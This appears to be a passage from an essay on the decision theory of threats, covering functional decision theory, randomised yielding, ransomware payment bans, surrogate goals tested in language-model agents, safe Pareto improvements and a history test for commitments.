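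A commenter replies that if such mistakes are rare, FDT agents still do better than causal decision theorists overall. Schwarz agrees that selfish FDT agents often do better on average across a population. But he prefers to judge a theory by its results in a wide range of decision problems, regardless of how people came to face them. By that standard, of two people who have both received the demand, the one who pays $1 does better.

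Another defence of FDT is that the target may be only a hypothetical version of herself, which the blackmailer has to consider to predict her accurately. If she is about to refuse, she is probably hypothetical, because he seldom blackmails people who refuse. Schwarz replies that he is sure he is real, and that nothing he does could make him hypothetical.

*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* describes a starker case, in which the chooser knows about the error. She must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn her to death if she takes it, and the right box is empty but costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor put the bomb in the left box because she expected the chooser to take the right one, and she wrote a note saying so. If the predictor had expected the chooser to take the left box, she would have put nothing in it. The predictor errs only once in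 a trillion trillion cases. The chooser is the last person in the universe, so her decision cannot influence anyone else.

FDT recommends the left box. A policy of taking it leads to death with a probability of 10⁻²⁴, while a policy of taking the right box always costs $100. By this calculation, paying is better only for someone who values her life at more than $10²⁶. *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* objects that the chooser can see the bomb, and that someone who is certain of each option's result should choose the better one.

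Yudkowsky and Soares accept that an FDT agent may do badly in the situation she actually faces, because she also considers situations she can now see did not occur. The disagreement is therefore about whether those situations should still count, so calculating the odds more carefully will not settle it.

### How much error FDT can tolerate

The odds do determine what FDT recommends. In Mechanical Blackmail, paying costs the target $1,000, and refusing costs her $1,000,000 if the blackmailer has already started the program. Yudkowsky and Soares suppose that the blackmailer has a 0.09% chance of wrongly predicting that someone who would refuse will pay. If the target's policy is to pay, she always receives the letter and loses $1,000. If it is to refuse, she receives it 0.09% of the time, and her average loss is

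0.0009 × $1,000,000 = **$900.**

She therefore refuses, even with the letter in her hand and knowing that the blackmailer has made a mistake.

Yudkowsky and Soares then say that she pays if the chance of error is 0.011%. This appears to be a slip for 0.11%, because at 0.011% refusing would cost her only $110 on average. She is indifferent between paying and refusing at 0.1%, or D/H.

| Chance that the blackmailer misjudges a refuser | Average loss from refusing | Loss from paying | FDT recommends |
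|---|---|---|---|
| 0.011% | $110 | $1,000 | Refuse |
| 0.09% | $900 | $1,000 | Refuse |
| 0.1% | $1,000 | $1,000 | Either |
| 0.11% | $1,100 | $1,000 | Pay |
| 1% | $10,000 | $1,000 | Pay |

FDT's advice to refuse therefore depends on how often threateners make mistakes. Few human blackmailers could predict a stranger's reaction with an error rate below one in a thousand, so at these stakes an FDT agent would usually pay. Bob would lose only ten times as much by refusing as by paying, so he can tolerate an error rate of up to 10%.

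The calculation assumes that the blackmailer never overlooks anyone who would pay. If she overlooked half of them, paying would cost only $500 on average, and FDT would recommend refusing only if the error rate were below 0.05%. In general, if ε is the chance that she threatens someone who refuses and δ is the chance that she overlooks someone who pays, refusing is better when

**ε / (1 − δ) < D / H.**

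The left-hand side is the unresponsive share u from the threat game.

The blackmailer's mistakes also cost her money, because she loses $1,000,000 each time a target refuses. Suppose she recognises everyone who would pay but mistakes 0.09% of refusers for payers. If half of a million possible targets would pay, she collects $500 million from them and loses $450 million on the 450 refusers she blackmails, so she makes a profit. If only 40% would pay, she collects $400 million and loses $540 million. She breaks even when about 47% would pay. Below that share, she does better not to blackmail anyone, so a person's risk of receiving a mistaken threat depends partly on how many others would pay.

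### Should a target yield to a mistake?

Suppose Alice has never heard of Bob's refusal policy and threatens him because she expects him to pay. Under the policy test, her threat is unresponsive, so Bob should yield if that would be less bad for him than the threat being carried out, but under the expectation test he should refuse.

To apply the policy test, Bob has to consider how often threateners like Alice would threaten him under each policy, as FDT does when it uses the blackmailer's error rate. He cannot rely only on the threat in front of him, because every threat that reaches a target who refuses looks unresponsive to his policy. If Bob pays because the threat looks unresponsive, he is no longer someone who refuses, and an Alice who expected him to pay was right.

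The argument for yielding is that refusing cannot prevent a mistake by someone who knows nothing about the target's policy, and refusing costs Bob $9,000 more than paying. If he could recognise genuine mistakes, and paying in those cases did not affect anyone else's behaviour, he would do better to pay in them and refuse all other threats.

But yielding to a mistaken threatener can affect other threateners, because it gives them less reason to avoid mistakes. Suppose half of the possible targets yield and the other half refuse. If Alice threatens everyone without checking, she gains $1,000 from each target who yields and loses $500 on each who refuses, so she averages $250 per target. If she finds out who refuses and leaves them alone, she averages $500. Knowing the targets' policies is therefore worth up to $250 per target to her.

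Now suppose that those who refuse make an exception for threateners who did not know their policy. If Alice does not know a target's policy, she collects $1,000 from everybody. If she checks first, she can collect only from the half who always yield, so she makes $500 on average. This gives her a reason not to check.

A predictor can benefit from errors in a similar way. In Mechanical Blackmail, an FDT agent refuses a blackmailer whose error rate is 0.09% but pays one whose error rate is 0.11%. If targets know her accuracy, the blackmailer would therefore do better with a slightly worse prediction method. To prevent this, an agent has to ask why the method is inaccurate as well as how inaccurate it is. If the blackmailer chose a less accurate method because targets would then pay, the error rate itself depends on how targets respond to it.

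Alice may also pretend to be mistaken, telling Bob that she had never heard of his policy. He will usually find this hard to disprove. If he pays everyone who says this, his policy protects him only from honest threateners and those who do not know about the exception.

Parfit's island is the strongest case for yielding because both men are transparent, so the man with the bomb cannot pretend to have forgotten the threat-ignorer's disposition. But if the threat-ignorer is known to make an exception for people who have forgotten it, the man with the bomb has a reason to make himself forget. He could do this with a drug, much as the target in Schelling's Case uses a drug to protect himself.

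Parfit considers the objection that the man should have adopted a more careful disposition to ignore threats except when doing so would be disastrous. Gauthier replies that the man may reasonably have expected beforehand that any such exception would make the disposition less valuable. Parfit accepts this for the sake of argument and still thinks it is irrational to die for the coconut. One can agree with Parfit about the act and still conclude that a rule with the exception would protect people less well.

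The expectation test therefore seems safer when threateners can choose how much to find out or can fake ignorance. The argument for the policy test is stronger when a mistake is clearly genuine, the threatener had nothing to gain from making it, and nobody else will learn that the target paid. Bob could also use Yudkowsky's method and yield to apparent mistakes less than a third of the time.

### Where the mistake comes from

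A threatener who does not know the target's policy will usually stop once he learns about it. The target can tell him in advance, which harms the target much less than letting him learn from a refusal. After he has made the threat, telling him may still work if he can back down, but not if the threat is automatic or he has already committed himself to carrying it out.

A threatener may instead know the policy but not believe it. Suppose Alice thinks there is a 50% chance that Bob's announcement is a bluff, and that if it is, he would pay 80% of the time. She then puts the chance that he will pay at 40%, which is above her threshold of one third, so she threatens him. If he refuses, she lowers her estimate that he is bluffing to one in six and the chance that he would pay next time to about 13%, so she has no reason to threaten him again.

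Refusing can convince a threatener who doubted the target's policy, though too late to prevent her first threat. Like any refusal meant to build a reputation, it has to prevent nine later threats to make up for the target's loss from refusing. Yielding confirms that she was right to doubt him. If a target often yields despite announcing a refusal policy, threateners who doubt the policy are not misjudging him.

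A mistake about a target is hardest to correct when the threatener judges people by the average of their group. Suppose Alice knows only that half the people in Bob's town of 1,000 pay. If Bob switches from paying to refusing, that share falls by only a tenth of a percentage point, so Alice threatens him as before, mistaken about Bob even though her figure for the town may be accurate.

*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* uses a similar example against FDT. In it, a predictor knows only whether someone is Scottish or English, and that Scots tend to choose one way and the English another. She can predict people's choices better than chance without examining how any of them think. On the most natural reading of FDT, her prediction does not depend on the individual's decision procedure, so an FDT agent would treat the connection as only a statistical association. If she were a blackmailer,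 the agent would pay her.

The essay also argues that no sharp line separates studying a person from relying on statistics. Suppose one extortionist interviews Bob, another looks up his payment history, and a third looks up his postcode. FDT seems to require a definite point at which their predictions start to depend on his decision procedure. This is a problem for the theory, but a policy drafter can avoid it by estimating how much more often each extortionist would threaten Bob if he paid. That difference can shrink gradually as their methods become cruder.

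The result also changes if many people in the group reason the same way. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine ten people who must each decide whether to spend $1,000 to vote, and who each gain $1,000,000 if all ten vote. FDT agents who know they all reason alike will vote, because each treats the others' choices as depending on the same reasoning as her own.

Suppose that 40% of Bob's town reason as he does, and half of the others pay. If Bob's reasoning leads to payment, 70% of the town will pay and Alice will threaten them. If it leads to refusal, only 30% will pay, which is too few for her to make a profit. But if only 10% reason as he does, 45% of the town will still pay when that 10% refuse, so those who refuse will suffer the harm without deterring her. If half of the others pay, more than a third of the town would have to reason as Bob does for their refusal to deter her.

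### Ransomware and bans on paying

Ransomware is software that encrypts a victim's files so that the attackers can demand money for the key. Many gangs also copy the files and threaten to publish them. A gang often knows little about how a particular victim will respond, so it may have to rely on what similar organisations have done.

The gang spends money breaking in before it demands payment, and this is the preparation cost s. The execution cost c is close to zero because withholding the key costs almost nothing, so whether an attack is worthwhile depends mainly on s. If an attack costs $10,000 and the ransom is $200,000, the gang makes a profit when more than 5% of its victims pay.

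In practice, far more have paid. At Coveware, a company that negotiates with ransomware gangs for their victims, about 85% of cases ended in payment in early 2019 and 23% in the third quarter of 2025. Victims that hire a negotiator may not be typical, so the overall rate could differ. With the invented costs above, this decline would cut a gang's average income per attack from $170,000 to $46,000. Attacking would be much less profitable, but the gang would still have a strong reason to do it.

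A law against paying can make a whole group refuse even if its members would not refuse individually. In 2021 North Carolina prohibited state agencies and local governments from paying ransoms or negotiating with attackers. Florida prohibited its state agencies, counties and municipalities from paying in 2022. The British government consulted on a similar ban in January 2025 and said in July that it intended to apply one to public bodies and operators of critical national infrastructure. Other organisations would have to notify the government before paying.

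There is little good evidence on whether the two American bans reduced attacks on the organisations they cover. Gangs continued to attack public bodies in both states, but this does not show that the bans failed, because there might have been more attacks without them. A useful study would compare similar public bodies in states with and without bans, before and after the laws took effect. Each state has relatively few serious attacks a year, and victims do not always report them, so even a substantial effect could be hard to detect.

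A partial ban can fail if gangs do not distinguish between the organisations it covers and the others. Suppose 10% of possible victims obey a ban, and 25% of the rest pay. The overall payment rate is then 22.5%, and gangs that attack indiscriminately have almost as much reason to continue as before. The covered organisations still suffer attacks, and they can no longer limit the damage by paying.

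By checking targets first, gangs could avoid wasting $10,000 on each organisation that cannot pay. Only a tenth of possible victims are in this group, so checking would save an average of $1,000 per organisation and would be worthwhile only if it cost less than that. Public bodies should be fairly easy to recognise, but some gangs break into whatever systems they can reach and only then find out whose they are. By then they have already spent most of their preparation cost, so even a ban they know about and believe gives them little reason to stop.

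## Choosing a response when the kind of threatener is hidden

When Alice demands $1,000, Bob usually can't reliably tell why she threatened him. She may have committed herself to the threat before she had heard of him, she may enjoy carrying it out, or she may have mistaken him for someone who pays. She may also be an ordinary extortionist who would have left a known refuser alone. Bob needs a policy that does tolerably well against all of these threateners.

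### Four policies at the same stakes

Suppose again that Bob would receive 100 threats if his policy were to yield, and that pressing the button costs Alice $500. The costs below are calculated from these invented stakes. The second column divides Bob's total loss by the number of unresponsive threats, which are the only ones he receives if his policy deters everyone else.

| Policy | Cost per unresponsive threat | Total if 5 in 100 are unresponsive | Total if 20 in 100 are unresponsive |
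|---|---|---|---|
| Always yield | $20,000 at 5%, $5,000 at 20% | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Always refuse | $10,000 | $50,000 | $200,000 |
| Yield just under a third of the time | About $7,000 | $35,000 | $140,000 |
| Selective rule, recognising 80% of unresponsive threats | $2,800 | $14,000 | $56,000 |

If Bob yields at random just under a third of the time, he loses $1,000 in those cases and $10,000 in the rest. Under the selective rule, he pays $1,000 for each of the 80% of unresponsive threats that he recognises and loses $10,000 on each one he misses. Always yielding is cheaper than this imperfect rule only when more than about 36% of threats are unresponsive.

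The last row assumes that Bob mistakes fewer than a third of responsive threats for unresponsive ones. If he made this mistake 40% of the time, a responsive Alice would gain $100 on average by threatening him. If five threats in a hundred were unresponsive, Bob would then receive the other 95 too, at an average cost of $6,400 each. His total loss would rise from $14,000 to more than $600,000.

He can avoid this by paying only some of the threats that look unresponsive. If he misjudges half of the responsive threats, he can pay just under two-thirds of those that look unresponsive. A responsive Alice then has slightly less than a one in three chance of payment, and each unresponsive threat costs him about $5,200. If he misjudges only 10% of responsive threats, he can pay every threat that looks unresponsive and about a quarter of those that look responsive, which reduces the cost to about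 $2,330. If his judgement is no better than chance, his best option is to yield at random, which costs $7,000. Even a poor test therefore lowers his cost, provided that he adjusts how often he pays to suit its error rate.

These figures assume that Alice cannot tell in advance how Bob will classify her. Suppose he misjudges 20% of responsive threateners, and each threatener knows whether he will misjudge her. Then 19 of the 95 responsive threateners know that he will pay, so they threaten him. Paying them $19,000 raises his total loss to $33,000, only slightly less than the $35,000 he would lose by yielding at random. He would lose more if threateners deliberately changed how they look to him.

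### Where random yielding comes from

The random policy comes from the $10 Ultimatum Game. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Ultimatum Game*, considers a responder who thinks that $5 each is fair. If she rejected everything below $5, she and a proposer who thought $4.99 was fair would both leave with nothing. If she accepted everything, proposers would offer her $1. He suggests that she accept an offer of q dollars, where q is below 5, with probability

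**(5 / (10 − q))^1.01.**

The exponent makes the probability slightly lower than 5/(10 − q). She accepts $4 about 83% of the time and $1 about 55% of the time, so the proposer averages just under $5 in both cases. He never gains from a low offer, but if he honestly disagrees with her about what is fair, they usually still reach a deal. With twelve tokens to divide, she would accept a 7:5 split slightly less than six times in seven.

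Yudkowsky's earlier post on step-by-step concessions, *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013), ruled out ever giving in to blackmail. A target who randomises can sometimes give in, because the threatener can do worse on average even though he does well whenever the target gives in.

One inequality covers both the Ultimatum Game and threats. Let F be what the other side would get if it dealt fairly. An unfair demand is unprofitable if p × D − (1 − p) × c is less than F, or

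**p < (F + c) / (D + c).**

A proposer who keeps $6 when $5 is fair loses nothing further if the responder rejects his offer, so the limit is 5/6. Alice has no fair claim to Bob's money, so F is zero and the limit is 500/1,500, or one third.

Real responders are harsher than Yudkowsky's rule requires. In the experiments he cites, they accepted $4 in 79% of cases, $3 in 45% and $1 in 20%. A proposer earned $4.80 on average by offering $5 and only $1.80 by offering $1. But people who scored well on a test of reflective thinking were lenient enough to exploit. They accepted $4 about 92% of the time, so offering them $4 earned the proposer $5.52 on average, compared with $4.95 for an equal split.

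### When the odds are hard to set

Random yielding fails if Alice has no fair claim and carrying out the threat costs her nothing, because the limit for p is zero when F and c are both zero. Suppose Bob pays 1% of the time. Alice gains an average of $10 per threat, so all 100 threats arrive, and Bob loses an average of $9,910 on each, or $991,000 in total. If he refused strictly and the indifferent threateners kept quiet, he would lose $50,000 to the five unresponsive threats. Paying every time would cost him $100,000. Any chance of payment attracts all 100 threats, so every rate between zero and 100% is worse than always paying.

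Even strict refusal relies on threateners choosing not to threaten when they have nothing to gain or lose by it. A commenter under *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* uses "pirates" for people who, when two outcomes are equally good for them, choose the one that is worse for others. To deter a pirate, Bob has to ensure that threatening him leaves the pirate worse off, even if only through the effort of preparing the threat.

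Bob often doesn't know what carrying out the threat would cost Alice. If he assumes $500, he may yield a third of the time. But if the true cost is $200, he can safely yield at most one time in six, and yielding a third of the time gives her an average profit of $200. The cautious choice is to refuse when he doesn't know the payoffs, or to base his odds of yielding on the lowest cost he considers plausible.

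Caution makes sense because yielding too rarely costs Bob much less than yielding too often. Compared with strict refusal, yielding a third of the time saves him $3,000 on each unresponsive threat, but each responsive threat he fails to deter costs him about $7,000. He saves $15,000 on five unresponsive threats, but loses $21,000 if just three of the 95 responsive threateners are undeterred because their costs are lower than he thought.

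The safe rate also depends on how other targets respond. Yudkowsky supposes that most responders accept a $3 offer 70% of the time, which earns proposers $4.90 on average. If more than one responder in fourteen is a "dove" who accepts it 90% of the time, the average rises above $5, making the low offer more profitable than an even split. Likewise, if 10% of the people Alice might threaten always pay and she cannot recognise them, the others must pay less than 26% of the time to deter her.

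#### Repeated offers

The simple rule assumes that Alice makes only one demand. If she can repeat her demand after each refusal and Bob draws lots again each time, three demands give her about a 70% chance of payment. Bob therefore needs to draw once for the whole encounter and keep to the result.

A proposer in the Ultimatum Game can also use a low first offer to test the responder. He first proposes to keep $9 of the $10, which she accepts about 55% of the time, and offers an equal split if she refuses. He averages about $7.20 this way. A responder who expects further offers can prevent this by rejecting the first one, explaining her rule, and drawing lots only when an offer is final.

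A buyer may struggle to tell which offer is final. A seller may return with a lower price because he was testing her, or because another sale fell through and he learned that his lamp was worth less than he thought. The Ultimatum Game rule does not resolve how she should treat second offers. If she ignores them, she loses deals with honest sellers, but if she considers each one afresh, she encourages sellers to test her.

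#### Disputed fairness

Suppose Alice is a contractor who demands $1,000 for past work and will otherwise start a dispute that costs her $500 and Bob $10,000. If Bob thinks he owes her nothing, he should yield less than a third of the time. If he thinks he owes her $400, F is $400 and the limit rises to 60%. He can offer the $400 at once, but if she honestly believes she is owed the full amount and will not accept less, a dispute still follows at least 40% of the time.

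The rule removes her reason to exaggerate her claim, but it does not make them agree. People who deal with each other repeatedly may come to share an idea of what is fair. But a party that revises its idea of fairness after every refusal gives the other side a reason to refuse.

#### Showing that the odds are real

Alice has to believe the odds Bob states, and she can learn almost nothing about them from one encounter. Even 100 public cases may not be enough. If a target yields 30% of the time, the number of payments in 100 cases could easily fall anywhere from 21 to 39, so Alice could not be sure that the true rate was below a third. An insurer or government with many cases might publish its record or let an auditor supervise the draw, but a family facing its only kidnapping has no record to publish.

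Bob also has to follow the result of the draw. If the result is "refuse", he can still save $9,000 by paying, so when he has to refuse, a random policy is as hard to keep to as strict refusal.

### Judging the type from evidence

People respond differently to an unfair offer depending on why someone made it. Yudkowsky describes a version of the Ultimatum Game, discussed by Falk and colleagues, in which the experimenter prohibits the proposer from offering more than $2. Responders accept $2 far more often when they know about this limit. They seem to care whether the proposer could have treated them better, much as the selective rule requires. In real cases, the target has to work out for himself whether the other person had that choice.

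Evidence that Alice will carry out her threat doesn't by itself show that the threat is unresponsive. *Factors of extortion scenarios* mentions carrying out part of a threat as a way to show commitment. That might convince Bob that Alice will carry out the rest, but she may still have chosen him because he looked likely to give in. Baumann also points out that both sides want to seem firm whatever they intend, so a target should adjust its beliefs only as much as the strength of the signal warrants. A sacrifice that an ordinary threatener would be unwilling to make is better evidence than an announcement, which is easy to make.

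**Threats against people with other policies.** How often the threatener targets people with other policies is the most direct evidence, because it bears on the policy test. Suppose a gang has threatened 40 of 200 firms known to pay and 6 of 200 similar firms known to refuse. It threatens refusers 15% as often as payers, which is above Bob's limit of 10%, so yielding looks cheaper. But with only six threats against refusers, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to over 30%. The comparison also requires firms that are similar apart from their policies, and firms that have paid often hide it.

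Bob cannot tell from the figures whether a gang is indifferent to refusals or mistaken about which firms refuse. To find out, he needs to know what the gang had learned about the firms before it threatened them.

It is often easier to find out what Alice did after earlier refusals, but a history of carrying out threats is weak evidence of her type if she still had targets ahead of her. In the example with twenty targets, an ordinary Alice would press the button early on to keep her reputation, as a committed one would. Her behaviour is more informative if she had no later targets to impress. It is even more useful to know whether she threatened someone again after learning that he always refuses, since a responsive threatener would have stopped.

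An outsider can often estimate roughly what a threatener stands to lose by carrying out the threat, but the same loss is compatible with several types of threatener. One who risks $1,000,000 for $1,000 may be bound by an earlier commitment, or she may be almost certain, rightly or wrongly, that the target will pay. One who risks nothing may enjoy the harm, or she may be trying only because she has nothing to lose. The target needs to know her net gain from a refused threat, which can include satisfaction or standing among her allies, and these are much harder for him to observe than money.

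**When the commitment was made.** A dated contract or program may prove that Alice committed herself before Bob announced his policy. This is strong evidence that the announcement did not influence her, but she may have already known how people like Bob usually respond. Yudkowsky contrasts a robot designed to reject any offer below $9 with a field that yields an unfairly small amount of grain. Nobody built the field to extract concessions, so refusing the grain is pointless. Bob cannot tell from the date alone whether Alice's contract or program is more like the robot or the field, because he also needs to know why someone made it.

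This evidence can be useful without being conclusive. Suppose 5% of threats are unresponsive, and a clue appears in 80% of unresponsive threats but only 20% of responsive ones. Among 100 threats, the clue appears in 4 unresponsive and 19 responsive ones. About 17% of the threats with the clue are unresponsive, above the 10% limit. Bob therefore does better by paying all the threats with the clue than by refusing them all, even if threateners know in advance whether they show it.

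At these stakes, a clue justifies payment if it is slightly more than twice as common in unresponsive threats as in responsive ones. If only 1% of threats are unresponsive, the clue must be more than eleven times as common. Clues with the same cause should not count twice, as when a leaked gang manual and a member's confession both repeat the leader's boast. Bob should also set his criteria before any threat arrives, because someone about to lose $10,000 will want to conclude that payment is justified.

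### Surrogate goals

The four policies leave the $10,000 harm unchanged. Another approach replaces it with something harmless to the target, so he loses less when refusal fails to deter a threatener. Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, according to *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, a page by the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems. Baumann published the first post about the idea in 2017 and called it a *surrogate goal*.

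Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, explain how an AI agent could use one on someone's behalf. With Bob's stakes, it would work like this:

1. Bob lets an agent decide how to respond to threats.
2. He chooses an act that would cost Alice as much as pressing her button but would not harm him, such as burning $500 of her own money.
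3. He makes the agent care as much about preventing that act as about saving his $10,000. It then yields to "pay or I burn $500" exactly as often as to "pay or I press the button".
4. He lets Alice verify this before she decides what to threaten.
5. Alice threatens to burn her money. If the agent yields, she gets $1,000. If it refuses and she carries out the threat, she loses $500 and Bob loses nothing.

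If the agent yields just under a third of the time, each unresponsive threat costs Bob about $333 instead of about $7,000. Alice still risks $500 to gain $1,000, so the arrangement deters responsive threateners as well as before. Bob also does not need to estimate how likely she is to threaten him, which he would have to do if he offered her a fixed sum to leave him alone.

If the two threats work equally well and cost Alice the same, she has no reason to choose the harmless one. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (April 2026) suggests making the harmless threat slightly cheaper for her. For example, the agent might respond to a threat to burn $490 as it would to a threat to press a button that costs her $500. If Alice doubts that it will, Bob can lower the $490 further. He could instead make the agent less willing to yield to ordinary threats, but Oesterheld and colleagues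 warn that this could backfire if the threatener ignores the surrogate goal.

#### Which threateners would switch

A surrogate goal helps against a committed threatener who has bound herself to threaten something but can still choose the harm, or who learns about the goal before building her device. It does not help against a program that is already running and can only destroy Bob's money.

Among **threateners who do not mind the cost**, a harmless substitute works best with those who carry out threats to show that they keep their word, provided that burning their own money impresses their audience as much as harming Bob would. Someone who enjoys Bob's loss, or a group that wants publicity for killing a hostage, would get much less from the substitute.

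A surrogate goal helps against a **mistaken threatener** who knows about it but wrongly expects the agent to pay. The threatener burns his money, and Bob is unharmed. But someone who has never heard of Bob's refusal policy has probably never heard of his surrogate goal either, and the forgetful man on Parfit's island might forget both.

#### Keeping the agent willing to yield

Once Alice has switched to the harmless threat, Bob loses nothing if the agent refuses but still loses $1,000 if it yields, so he has a reason to make it refuse more often. If Alice expects this, she is better off if she keeps threatening to press the button.

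DiGiovanni discusses two conditions that might reassure her. *Participation independence* requires that Bob bargain as he would have if she had not accepted the arrangement. *Foreknowledge independence* requires that he bargain as he would have if he had known beforehand that she would not accept it. Researchers have not settled which condition is necessary. The second is stricter about timing, because Bob may bargain more firmly today if he knows that a surrogate goal will protect him later. This is a reason to adopt the goal before making other commitments about threats.

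The problem largely disappears for a target who always refuses. His agent refuses the harmless threat just as it would refuse the ordinary one, so Alice loses nothing by switching. But her only incentive to switch is that the harmless threat is easier to carry out, since he won't pay in either case.

#### Tests with language models

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models could treat ordinary and surrogate threats alike. They wrote 101 scenarios with the help of GPT-4. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spend money spreading rumours about a restaurant owner unless he buys a listing in its directory. In the surrogate version, it threatens to burn the same amount of its own money.

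Simply instructing a model to adopt the surrogate goal worked poorly. Training a model on examples and using three separate prompts both worked much better. With the three prompts, the model first decided whether the threat was a surrogate one, then translated it into the ordinary threat, and finally answered the translation without seeing the original. Training best matched the responses to surrogate threats with those to ordinary threats, and the three-prompt method did almost as well.

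The three-step method had fewer side effects than training. The researchers wrote 1,216 scenarios in which a model could stop money from burning although nobody had made a threat. In these scenarios, the three-step method changed the models' choices by about 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the model, compared with about 9 points for the trained model. Smaller changes are better here because an agent that wasted Bob's resources on stopping every banknote from burning would protect him poorly.

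The models included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which are old by the standards of 2026. GPT-3.5 often refused to translate threats, so under the three-step method it gave usable answers for only 55 of the 101 scenarios. The experiments also tested only the target's side. They show that an agent can respond to both kinds of threat in nearly the same way, but they don't show that real threateners would believe this and switch.

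### Safe Pareto improvements

A surrogate goal is an example of a *safe Pareto improvement*, a change in how people bargain that leaves everyone at least as well off as before, whatever strategies they started with. It is "safe" because nobody has to predict how the original conflict would have ended or agree on what outcome is fair.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) studies another example, *renegotiation*, for agents that can read each other's programs. Each agent keeps its original demand. If the demands clash, both programs propose less destructive outcomes, which take effect only if the proposals match. Under certain conditions, neither agent ends up worse off than if it had given in completely. The agents must commit independently, be able to verify what the other would have done in different circumstances,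 and not expect the other to bargain harder because they use renegotiation.

Renegotiation would limit Bob's loss from a clash to $1,000, but it would also remove Alice's $500 loss. If she risked nothing by threatening him, any chance of his yielding would make a threat worthwhile. Alice might therefore make threats that she would not have made in the original game, unless Bob always refuses or can make his willingness to renegotiate depend on how she behaves. A surrogate goal avoids this problem because Alice still has to burn her own money.

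Researchers have looked for safe improvements that require less of the parties. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025), for example, uses commitments that others can verify afterwards. The parties don't have to predict the outcome, only accept that games with the same structure will turn out in corresponding ways. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) considers an outsider who can choose which of two games other people will play. The outsider can sometimes know that one game is better without knowing which of several stable outcomes the players would reach in either.

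In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) study *token games*. Before a conflict, the parties agree to play a symbolic version of it, perhaps by writing their moves on paper, and commit to real actions and payments for each result. The symbolic game keeps the structure of the original, so they should play it the same way, but its outcomes are better. In one version of Chicken, if both drivers dare, each loses 9 points in the original game but only 2 in the token game.

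In tests of several methods on 50,000 random two-player games of each size from three to nine moves per player, allowing payments between the players made safe improvements much more common and more valuable. Payments also tended to make it harder for the players to agree on which improvement to use, because the gains could be redistributed.

However, payments do not help Alice and Bob. Their combined wealth is already as high as it can be if Alice makes no threat, or if she makes one and Bob pays. Changing either outcome would make one of them worse off, so a safe improvement must leave both as they are. Bob loses nothing in the first case and $1,000 in the second, and his loss from refusing must also stay at $10,000 to preserve the structure of the game.

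Sauerberg and Oesterheld's method of selling a claim to an outsider works here in principle. Alice and Bob could sell an investor the right to receive $10,500 if Alice threatens and Bob refuses. In that case, Alice would pay the investor $500 and Bob would pay $10,000, instead of Alice destroying the money. An investor who thought this had a 5% chance of happening might pay up to $525 for the claim, and Alice and Bob would share the proceeds.

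Each would be about $262 better off whatever happened, but Bob would still lose almost the whole $10,000 in a clash. Alice would also have to sign the agreement before threatening him, so it could not help against someone already bound to press the button. If such agreements became common, people might pose as potential threateners to collect their share of the price.

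## Whether threateners can exploit the exception

Under the selective rule, Bob pays when a threat does not depend on his policy. An ordinary extortionist, whom he would refuse, can therefore profit by making her threat independent of his policy, or making it look independent. If enough extortionists do this, the exception brings back the threats that refusal was supposed to prevent.

The usual example is a driver who swerves to avoid a rolling boulder. She would also swerve to avoid a charging animal that cannot reason about her. This gives anyone who wants her to swerve a reason to behave like a boulder, for instance by never studying how other people decide. He might also start a program that he cannot stop, or send a messenger with no authority to discuss terms, much as companies employ customer service staff to turn complainants away without ever passing their complaints upwards.

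Ignorance can be as useful as a binding commitment. *Thomas C. Schelling's "Strategy of Conflict"*, a review of Schelling's book, retells a story about two people who have to meet to win a prize. One has a radio that can transmit but not receive, so the other cannot argue with him about where to meet. She travels for two days to reach him, and after they split the prize, she learns that he broke the radio on purpose. Schelling also mentions firms that use collecting agencies, which pass on demands to debtors without having to listen to their pleas.

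### The history test

One reply is that a driver should swerve for natural boulders, but not for boulders that somebody created to make people swerve. The *history test* generalises this: Bob refuses if someone created the threatener's commitment, device or delegate because they expected targets to yield to it, even though nothing he does now can affect the threat. The creator need not have had Bob in mind, since someone who turns herself into a boulder because she expects some drivers to swerve is threatening all of them.

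The idea appears in the comments under *The Blackmail Equation*, an online essay about a baron who blackmails a countess. One commenter suggests that the countess give in only to blackmailers who would blackmail her even if she had absolutely committed herself to refusing, unless someone had deliberately modified them to be that way. Another objects that any normal blackmailer would qualify. The first replies that most would not, because they leave people alone if they know those people will refuse.

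The legal scholar Elhauge proposes a related distinction in contract law, a "contrived-threat test" for cases where someone agrees to change a contract under pressure. A threat is contrived if the threatened act would not have happened had threats been impossible. A supplier who would have stopped deliveries anyway because his costs had risen is only giving a warning.

The policy test concerns Bob's own policy, while the history test concerns what targets in general do. Let C be the event that someone creates the commitment. The share of such commitments that would exist anyway is

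**v = P(C | do(targets refuse)) / P(C | do(targets yield)).**

If v is 0, the commitments exist only because targets yield, and if it is 1, they would exist even if no target yielded. As with u, targets lose less overall by refusing if v is below D/H. But the benefit comes from all the targets' refusals combined, while each target who refuses bears his own loss. The formula also assumes that creators predict targets correctly, so Bob has to deal separately with a creator who wrongly expected people to yield.

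### Boulders, delegates and rewritten goals

A natural boulder passes easily. Nothing in its past depended on whether anyone would swerve, so the driver should swerve.

Suppose a man rolls boulders down a hill so that drivers will turn onto his private road, where he charges $20. He would not bother if he expected them to drive straight on, so under the history test the boulder is a threat to refuse. But refusing means hitting the boulder. If a driver values her life at $5 million, D/H is one in 250,000, and driving on makes sense only if almost no boulders would come down under a policy of refusal. She should swerve and call the police. The history test identifies threats that refusal might prevent, but she still has to compare what she would lose by refusing with what she would lose by giving in.

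When a delegate makes the threat, the target has to consider the motives of whoever sent him. A debt collector without authority to bargain will make the same demand of everyone, but his employer may have withheld that authority because debtors give up sooner when he can't bargain. Employers can also have mixed motives. If nine in ten companies would limit their staff's authority anyway because training is expensive, v is 0.9 and refusing achieves little.

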